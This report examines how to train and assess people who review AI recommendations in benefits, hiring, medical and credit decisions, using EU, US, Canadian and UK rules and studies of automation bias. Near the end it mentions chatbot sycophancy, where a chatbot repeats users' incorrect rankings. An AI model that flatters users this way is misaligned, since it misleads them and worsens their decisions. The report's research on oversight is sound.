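# Training and testing the people who review AI output in high-impact decisions

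## The reviewer's job and what the rules require

Public bodies, employers, hospitals and lenders use AI systems to score people or recommend decisions about them, such as whether a claimant must repay money, which applicants get an interview, which scan a doctor should look at first, or who gets a loan. These processes are high-impact because their decisions significantly affect a person's rights, safety, income, health or access to services. In many of them, a person called the reviewer examines the system's output on each case and can accept, change or refuse it before it takes effect.

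Reviewers are needed because AI systems make mistakes that somebody should catch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard, typically without specifying what it should consist of. People can also easily confuse two kinds of knowledge a reviewer might have. General AI literacy is broad knowledge of what AI is, what it can do and what its risks are, and isn't specific to any system or job. Role-specific competence is the demonstrated ability to review the output of one particular system in one particular job. Someone can have a lot of general AI literacy without any role-specific competence. For example, a caseworker may be able to explain machine learning but not know that the model she reviews never receives payslips that arrive late.

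### A benefits agency and its model

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency pays 10,000 claims a month and overpays 900 of them. Its model flags 1,000 claims as overpaid, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. Reviewers see only the flagged claims, so the other 9,000 go through unreviewed.

| | Truly overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
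| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 700 + 8,800 = 9,500 claims, so the agency could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But only 700 of the 1,000 flags are correct, or 70%, and a new reviewer who hears the 95% figure may well conclude that a flag is nearly always correct. The 95% comes mostly from the thousands of ordinary claims that no reviewer opens. A model that flagged nothing would be right about 9,100 claims, or 91%.

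The table also shows how much reviewers can help. If they accept every flag, 300 claimants a month get a demand for money they don't owe. Perfect reviewers would prevent all 300 of these demands and uphold the 700 correct flags. The agency would still miss the 200 overpaid claims that the model didn't flag, because reviewers never see them. Even with perfect reviewers, it finds only 700 of its 900 overpayments, or 78%.

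The example simplifies real life by assuming that somebody knows which claims are overpaid. A real agency learns this after an investigation, an appeal or an independent second review, and for most claims it never finds out.

### Judging cases, watching the system, checking compliance

Organisations often use the term "human oversight" for three jobs that need different people, or at least different information. Gaube and colleagues describe these jobs as layers in a preprint that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany.

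The reviewer's work is what they call real-time oversight, which means looking at individual outputs and halting, changing or overriding them before they do harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the benefits agency, a reviewer opens the claim of a cleaner with two employers, compares the flag with the wage records, and decides whether the agency should ask for money back.

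Systemic oversight covers how the system behaves over many cases. Someone in this role looks for drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as the world moves away from the data it was trained on, and can have the model recalibrated, redesigned or retrained. The benefits agency needs such a person to check whether three flags in ten are still wrong, or now four. To find out whether the model misses overpaid claims, the same person can check a random sample of the 9,000 unflagged claims. A sample of 450 would contain about ten overpaid claims on average.

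Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer at the agency checks that claimants know about the system, that the logs exist, and that the people who review flags have had the required training.

It matters which of these jobs an organisation is training people for. A reviewer works through one file at a time and can't tell from one file that the model wrongly flags part-time workers more often than anyone else. That pattern appears only in the aggregate, so Gaube and colleagues use group fairness as an example of something to monitor over many decisions. The analyst with the aggregate figures, however, doesn't know that the cleaner's second employer reported the same wages twice. An agency that expects its reviewers to guarantee the fairness of the whole system gives them a duty they can't carry out. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious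 way oversight can go wrong: people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

The layers overlap, though. Reviewers are often well placed to notice a problem with the system, since they may see the same odd flag for the third time in a week. Using a system and overseeing it are also harder to separate than the layers suggest. In Gaube and colleagues' brain scan example, the clinicians who use the AI tool to reach a diagnosis are part of the task, while the senior radiologist who audits their decisions is part of the oversight. Yet Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI report as a real-time overseer. The caseworker in the benefits agency likewise has both roles, because she uses the flag to do her job and is also the safeguard against its errors.

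### Override, escalation and automation bias

A reviewer who disagrees with the system has two main options. She can override it, which means changing or disregarding its output on a case, or she can escalate, which means passing a case or a suspected fault in the system to someone with more authority or expertise. If she finds that the model counted the cleaner's wages twice, she overrides the flag. If she suspects that every claim involving that employer has the same error, she should also escalate that suspicion. Gaube and colleagues count both overriding and escalating as forms of intervention. They add that to intervene, a person must understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to take it. The legal texts include the same condition in other words.

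Automation bias is the best-known reason a reviewer with both may still fail to act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, define it as the human tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions too readily. Researchers often understand it as a lack or misplacement of attention. It long predates current AI and is well documented in the aviation literature. It is hard to combat because it has technical, psychological, social and normative causes.

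The bias produces two kinds of mistake, which human-factors researchers call errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong output despite contrary evidence, for example by confirming the flag even though the wage records show the double count. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the system did not flag it. For instance, the model flags the cleaner's claim for undeclared earnings, and the reviewer checks the earnings but doesn't notice that the agency also has the wrong number of children on file.

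Because of how the agency arranged the work, reviewers never see the 200 overpaid claims that the model leaves unflagged, so these are not the reviewers' errors of omission. Whoever oversees the whole system is responsible for fixing the problem. Training aimed at automation bias can help reviewers only with the claims they see.

A reviewer who distrusts the model may make the opposite mistake and cancel correct flags. With 700 correct flags a month and 300 wrong ones, she has more opportunities to cancel a correct flag than to accept a wrong one. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard of effective oversight, which they call synergy, requires reviewers to intervene when outputs are wrong and rely on them when they are sound. A course that taught only suspicion would not prepare reviewers to meet that standard.

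### The AI Act's two duties

The European Union's AI Act divides its obligations between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A benefits agency that buys its model is a deployer. If it builds the model itself and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions and other documents. These definitions are in Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026.

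An agency can also become a provider unintentionally. Under Article 25 of the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This could happen to an agency that buys a general document-sorting tool and then uses it to decide whose benefits to claw back.

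Two articles bear on what staff must know, and they are very different in strength.

Under the general duty in Article 4, providers and deployers had to ensure the AI literacy of their staff until July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, replaced this with a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking into account the staff's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom the system will be used. The new text adds that nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators justified the change by saying that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

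Article 4 is now a duty to make an effort, so an agency that runs a sensible course has probably done most of what the article requires, regardless of how much its staff remember a month later. The article may still be less general than it looks, since an organisation that takes the context of use seriously might teach its reviewers about their own system.

Article 26(2), in the European Commission's online text of *Article 26*, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July amendment did not change this wording. The word "have" makes this a requirement about the reviewer when she is given the job, whereas Article 4 concerns what the organisation does. On the natural reading, an agency whose reviewers can't do the work is in breach no matter how much training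 it has paid for.

Article 26 lists competence separately from training, so a certificate of attendance should not be enough to show that a reviewer is competent. Authority means that the reviewer can change the outcome. Support is the vaguest of the four terms, and the article does not define it. A reasonable guess is that it covers the organisational factors that Gaube and colleagues list, such as time, resources and clear responsibilities. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

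Article 14, which covers the design of high-risk systems and applies mainly to providers, makes it a little clearer what this competence involves. Paragraph 4, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people who oversee it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each to the invented agency.

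| Article 14(4) | The overseer can | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies | The reviewer knows that three flags in ten are wrong and which sorts of claim produce them |
| (b) | remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | The reviewer notices that she has begun to confirm flags without opening the wage records |
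| (c) | interpret the output correctly | The reviewer treats a flag as a reason to check the claim, and not as a finding of fraud |
| (d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The reviewer can cancel a wrong flag, and the payment system carries out the cancellation |
| (e) | intervene in the operation or stop the system safely | Someone can halt the flagging when a corrupted wage file comes in |

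Items (b), (c) and (d) describe abilities used by a person reviewing a single case. Item (e) usually does not, because few agencies would want any one caseworker to be able to switch off the model for everybody. In item (a), understanding the system's limits is the reviewer's job, but monitoring its operation is largely somebody else's. Article 14 does not assign the abilities to roles, so a sensible deployer will do that itself and make sure that somebody is responsible for each of the five.

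Laux and Ruschemeier believe that item (b) is the first norm of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find nothing in the legislative history to explain why this bias is included and others, such as confirmation bias or aversion to algorithms, are not. The legal definition is also narrower than the psychological concept. It covers relying or over-relying on "the output produced", which fits a reviewer who confirms a wrong flag but fits less well when the output left something out.

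Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when the bias arises in the deployer's offices, under the deployer's targets and time limits. A provider can put a warning on the screen but has little control over how much time a reviewer gets for each claim. They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce the requirement. Proving that a reviewer over-relied on an output requires knowing the right answer, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. This is a harder problem in hiring than in overpayment cases, where the benefit rules and the claimant's income usually determine the correct amount.

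The Act covers the other two oversight jobs in separate provisions. Deployers must monitor the system's operation based on the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use (Article 26(5)). They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as they control them (Article 26(6)). Before public bodies first use most kinds of high-risk system, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which must describe how they implement human oversight (Article 27). That description is an obvious place for an agency to state what it expects its reviewers to be able to do.

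The Act requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, and not for decisions about benefits, jobs or credit. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses.

### When the European duties begin

Article 4 already applies, but the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, do not yet. Legislators postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to the recital that explains the change, the reasons were late technical standards, late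 guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, but that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the invented agency were in the EU and had bought its model this year, it could lawfully use it for almost four years without meeting Article 26(2). In the meantime, only the weaker of the two duties is in force, though data protection law and the agency's own administrative law still apply.

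### The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

The main text for US federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. It directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects when agencies deploy it. If such a system performs poorly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies, and if the agency can't properly mitigate the risk, it must stop using the system permanently. People who operate these systems need training specific to the system and to how the agency uses it.

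The memorandum treats general AI literacy separately, as the EU does. The larger agencies must publish AI strategies that explain, among other things, how they will achieve AI literacy for "non-practitioners involved in AI". Vought also tells agencies to set clear expectations for their workforce on appropriate use, particularly where AI supports consequential decisions. The memorandum governs only the federal agencies' own use of AI, excludes national security systems, and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who lost money because of an untrained operator could not rely on the memorandum itself.

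Canada has tied training to the stakes of a decision more explicitly than anyone else. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists human decision-makers as well as technology that replaces them, so it applies even to a model that only flags claims. Section 6.3.7 makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for giving employees adequate training in the design, function and implementation of the system, so that they can review, explain and oversee its operations. General AI literacy training would not meet this requirement, because employees must be trained in the system they work with and for the job they do with it.

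How much training depends on the impact level, from I to IV, that the department works out in an algorithmic impact assessment. As the directive stood in April 2024, its Appendix C set these tiers:

| Impact level | Expected effect of the decision | Training required |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Documentation on design and functionality |
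| III | High; can be difficult to reverse, ongoing | Documentation, and completed training courses |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses, and a means to verify completion |

The directive provides for a review every two years, so a department should check these tiers against the version now in force.

The training that reviewers must get depends on the decision's level, which can be open to dispute. One could argue that a wrong overpayment demand is a Level II matter because the agency can refund the money, in which case reviewers receive a document. One could equally argue for Level III, which requires them to take a course, because a refund does not restore a tenancy that a household lost when the demand made it fall behind on rent. Even at Level IV, the department has to verify only that its employees completed the training, not that they can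 now tell a wrong output from a right one.

In the United Kingdom the reviewer's training bears on a different legal question, namely whether there was a human decision in the first place. UK data protection law attaches restrictions and safeguards to significant decisions that are "solely" automated, and a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The draft guidance of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains what would count. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

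- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the power to change the decision, and the freedom to use her own judgement about it;
- have enough training and the right qualifications to grasp the logic of the system, its outputs, its limits and its risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

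The ICO describes the list as non-exhaustive and expects the reviewer to apply it in every decision about someone. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

The ICO's criteria give an organisation a strong reason to train its reviewers. If the benefits agency were British and its reviewers clicked "confirm" without understanding what the model can and cannot detect, its decisions might count as solely automated under those criteria, even though a person confirmed each one. The agency would then owe claimants safeguards, including information about the decisions, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The 9,000 unflagged claims are a harder case because no person reviews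 them. Leaving a payment as it is may well not be a significant decision, but if it is, checking an occasional sample of unflagged claims would not make it a human one.

These criteria come from draft guidance and could still change. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026, and the ICO (2026) consultation on it closed on 29 May. *AI and recruitment*, a briefing by the law firm Edwin Coe, expected the final guidance later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice that the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) confirms the regulator will develop. The ICO seems to have written the criteria because organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence of this, and its work with more than 30 employers suggested the same about recruitment, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance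 regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

### No syllabus and no pass mark

The European, Canadian and British provisions don't set a syllabus, minimum training hours, a test or a pass mark for reviewers. Article 14(4) comes closest to a syllabus, but the five abilities it lists are general enough to apply to a brain scanner as well as a benefits model, and it gives no method for showing that a person has them. The ICO's draft lists four things a reviewer should understand but gives no way to measure that understanding. In the United States, readers need to check each agency's own plans and procedures to find out whether it tests its operators against a threshold.

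This restraint is defensible. A single pass mark for every system would not make sense, because the errors that matter in credit scoring have little in common with those that matter in radiology, and Article 14(3) already requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks and the context. European bodies are still preparing technical standards that could supply some of the detail. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that those standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold deployers as well as providers to account. But the delay in producing the standards has already postponed the law, and they will not be much help to anyone who has to train reviewers this winter.

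Two hypothetical agencies use the same model, give their reviewers the same course and keep the same certificates on file. Each month, the model flags 700 claimants correctly and 300 wrongly at each agency, and the reviewers leave the correct flags alone. Reviewers change 30 of the wrong flags at the first agency and 240 at the second, so 270 claimants a month at the first and 60 at the second get a demand for money they do not owe. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer changes, is 10% at the first agency and 80% at the second. A regulator could argue that the first agency's reviewers lack the "necessary competence" that Article 26(2) requires, and the argument looks sound. But the regulator would need to know how many flags were wrong and how many of those the reviewers changed, and Article 26 does not expressly oblige either agency to collect those counts.

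## Why a general AI course does not prepare a reviewer

Reviewers at the two hypothetical agencies hold the same certificate, but those at one catch 10% of the wrong flags and those at the other catch 80%. The certificate doesn't reflect this difference because it records only that they finished a course. A general course explains what AI is, why AI systems make mistakes and why staff should check the output. That is useful, but a reviewer who opens the cleaner's claim already accepts that the model is sometimes wrong and has to work out whether it is wrong about this cleaner.

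### From "AI can err" to "this flag is wrong"

Even a course that taught her the model's exact error rate would not show her which flags are wrong. Suppose she knows only that three flags in ten are wrong. That figure applies equally to all 1,000 flags, so if she overrides three in ten, she can only pick them at random. She would cancel about 90 of the 300 wrong flags and 210 of the 700 correct ones. That would leave 210 claimants with demands for money they don't owe and 210 overpayments that the agency won't recover, a total of 420 wrong results, compared with 300 if she had accepted every flag.

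To do better, she must know how to tell the wrong flags from the correct ones, and that depends on the system. Suppose the model often counts wages twice when a claimant has two employers, so that 150 of the 200 flags on such claims are wrong. If she knew this and cancelled all 200 flags, she would reduce the number of wrong results to 200, made up of 150 wrong flags on other claims and the 50 correct flags she cancelled. She would do better still by checking the wage records on those 200 claims and cancelling only the flags with a double count. A general course can't teach her about the double counting, because it is specific to one model and one agency's data.

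A nurse with an excellent grasp of machine learning would not have known how often the Epic Sepsis Model was wrong. The model alerts staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did so, across 38,455 hospitalisations, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

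Reviewers also need practice. Someone who has read that the model double-counts wages may still miss it in a real file, where the two entries have different dates and spell the employer's name differently. They also need feedback, because people are poor judges of whether an AI system has helped or misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that the AI had influenced them, but apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped. Since every student attended the lecture, the pilot can't show what the lecture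 contributed.

### Twenty hours of training and three wrong recommendations

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between 20 June and 15 August 2025. The physicians had more general AI training than most reviewers are likely to get. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically, which is close to a reviewer's daily work.

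Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources, but did not have to. Qazi and colleagues randomly gave 22 physicians the model's unaltered recommendations, and gave the other 22 a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know who had received which version scored the answers. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The preprint reports these results:

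| | Sound advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from the trial's statistical model and are slightly larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. Scores also varied more among physicians who received wrong advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7 among those who did not.

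The averages understate how badly these physicians did on the cases with flawed advice, because half of the advice they received was sound. If they did as well on the three sound cases as the other physicians did on all six, their first choice was correct in only about 62% of the flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

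However, deference to the AI may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group had six sound recommendations, so a physician in the other group who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have had less help. The study would have needed another group working without AI advice to separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice.

Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so it did not measure how untrained physicians would have done. Wrong advice lowered the participants' scores by 14 points. Without the course they might have lost 28 points, in which case it halved the damage, or the same 14, in which case it did nothing. Sánchez concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. It does show that 20 hours of AI literacy training was not enough to protect these physicians. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating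 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited AI-trained physicians and tested whether a nudge could help them.

The trial was small, took place in one country and used advice that was wrong half the time, so its 14-point result is not a reliable estimate for a benefits office. But wrong advice still misled physicians after a 20-hour course, so an agency can't assume that an hour of e-learning will enable its reviewers to catch wrong flags, even if it may help the agency meet its duty under Article 4 of the AI Act.

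### What professional experience adds

An employer might hope that an experienced caseworker will recognise a bad flag even if she knows little about AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar hope with 27 radiologists. The experiment predates current AI systems, and its AI was simulated, but the radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a new product.

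Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave it some credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

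| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (more than 15 years on average) | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who tested them only on correct outputs would have seen no reason to prefer experienced readers to beginners. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category in two or three of the 12 cases on average. Very experienced readers did so in five or six, but still got more than half wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the category, an error comparable to a wrong overpayment flag.

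Sánchez cautions that the readings had no clinical consequences and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. But that rate happens to match the invented agency's three wrong flags in ten, and a reviewer who sees only flags or alerts can face a much higher one, as with the sepsis model. A more serious weakness is that the result for very experienced readers comes from only five people.

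Later studies, which are no larger, also found that experience helps. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge real autism cases, some with the help of a tool that was occasionally wrong. When the tool was wrong, trainees got none of the cases right, while clinicians who had completed their medical training got two-thirds right. None of the participants had formal education in AI, so the difference did not come from an AI course. But only about half of the participants saw a wrong suggestion, and each of those saw just one. The fully trained clinicians did slightly worse when the tool was right (56%) than when it was wrong (67%), a sign of how noisy such small samples are. A breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also reports a marked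 protective effect of more advanced radiological training (odds ratio 0.09), but the participants were only 20 residents, who read text descriptions instead of images.

Professional skill may also help less when a system flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They made more errors of omission with AI, although they could find many of the same cancers unaided.

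In another experiment from the same review, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This suggests that part of the problem is how people take advice when they are unsure, which lessons about how AI works don't obviously address. The veteran radiologist can notice that the suggestion is wrong because she can reach her own reading of the image. Similarly, a caseworker needs to know the benefit rules well enough to calculate the right payment herself.

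### Courses compared with no course

To find out what a literacy course contributes, researchers have to compare how people use AI output after taking the course with how others use it without the course. Chiang and Yin studied this subject in 2022 in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*. More recent experiments mostly involve pupils and online volunteers, who have less at stake and less knowledge than professional reviewers.

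*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were incorrect. They adopted the incorrect recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, students who had read the text became more likely to ignore correct advice. If reviewers in a benefits agency responded the same way, they would cancel more correct flags without catching more wrong ones.

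Telling people to be sceptical may do no better. Peters and Scharlau asked participants to classify geometric shapes with AI advice that got worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They randomly assigned American adults either to an 11-minute video on the history of AI or to LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 274 participants in the final sample then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The odds that the chatbot persuaded them were 42% lower after LLMimic than after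 the video (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96).

However, people can become harder to persuade without getting better at spotting errors. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance to manipulative and legitimate requests alike. They did see some signs of discernment. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had used LLMimic offered more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot than those who had watched the video.

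Psychologists have a measure for this distinction, called sensitivity or d′. Applied to a reviewer, it is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate),

where the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that she changes, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer who overrides three flags in ten at random has a rate of 30% on both counts, so her d′ is zero. If a lecture on the dangers of AI makes her override half of all flags at random, both rates rise to 50% and her d′ is still zero. She now catches 150 wrong flags and cancels 350 correct ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong flags and cancels 10% of the correct ones has a d′ of about 2.1. General warnings can easily change how often people reject output, but a reviewer's training has to raise d′.

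*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils at a French middle school who had attended a two-hour AI literacy workshop with 40 who had not. Two days after the workshop, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked information needed for a good answer. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the control group. After accepting a poor prompt, the workshop group asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were modestly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

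This is the best evidence here that a short course can change what people do with AI output, but it has limits. Pupils who took the workshop were better at telling good prompts from poor ones than those who didn't (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop was also less general than its name suggests. Pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and revising the prompt, although not on the science problems they would later face. This practice may have changed their behaviour more than the explanation of how language models work did, but the study can't separate the two.

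The study found that when control pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored lower than when they accepted it, while workshop pupils showed no such drop. This is a reason to worry about teaching suspicion without knowledge, since people who don't know what to put in place of sound work may make the result worse by rejecting it.

A general course also does not reliably prevent errors that begin with the user. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that training in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice people got, because the chatbot repeated their incorrect rankings less often. Users' errors still spread into its responses, which worsened both the feedback and the users' final performance. Koyuturk and colleagues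 suggest that prompting and AI literacy alone may be insufficient. A caseworker who asks a chat assistant to confirm her theory about a claim would run the same risk.

### Why course scores are a poor guide

Many organisations will want evidence that a course worked, and the cheapest way to get it is a questionnaire at the end. The experiments suggest that an employer can learn little from one about how people will use AI output. Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic raised people's self-reported AI literacy, but these scores did not predict whether the chatbot persuaded them. Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation between pupils' views of generative AI, including how well they thought they knew its limits, and their final scores (r = 0.01). They add that nobody has formally validated their questionnaire for that age group.

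AI literacy may even come with overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which ChatGPT users of all skill levels overestimated their own performance, and AI-literate users did so more than novices. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a course makes anyone overconfident. People who are already comfortable with AI may choose to learn more about it. Still, a reviewer may feel well prepared when she isn't, so her manager shouldn't rely on her self-assessment.

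*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that, among the students it covers, AI literacy predicted how they relied on AI but not how much, which was mainly predicted by motivation. If a general course led people to use AI more critically, that would be worthwhile, but a benefits agency would still have to check whether it led to fewer wrong demands.

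### What general courses are good for

General courses are still worth paying for. They give people a shared vocabulary, which helps when a caseworker wants to report that the model has begun to double-count wages and needs the analyst to mean the same thing by "error rate" and "drift". They also reach people who will never review a flag but whose choices affect those who do, such as the manager who decides how many claims a reviewer must clear in a day, the official who buys the model, or the call handler who explains a demand to a claimant. Training each of them in the details of the flagging model would be expensive and mostly pointless.

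General courses can also correct mistaken beliefs that would hinder specific training. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that users often don't realise how a language model's output could be flawed, and that literacy efforts could address this. It adds that benchmark scores may mean little to the general public and proposes simpler summaries of expected performance. A new reviewer who thinks "95% accurate" means that 95% of flags are correct has a similar problem, and an hour on base rates (the share of all claims that are truly overpaid) would help her a lot.

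The strongest claim for general courses is that specific training won't work without them, and medical researchers often write as though this were true. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 licensed physicians, calls adequate training in capabilities, limitations and appropriate use essential before clinical deployment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models may help physicians more when combined with AI literacy training.

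A general AI course could teach prompting, but that is of no use to a caseworker whose model only flags claims. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians reasoned no better with GPT-4 than without it, with median scores of 76% and 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers who ran the trial suggested poor prompting as one possible reason, but they did not test that explanation.

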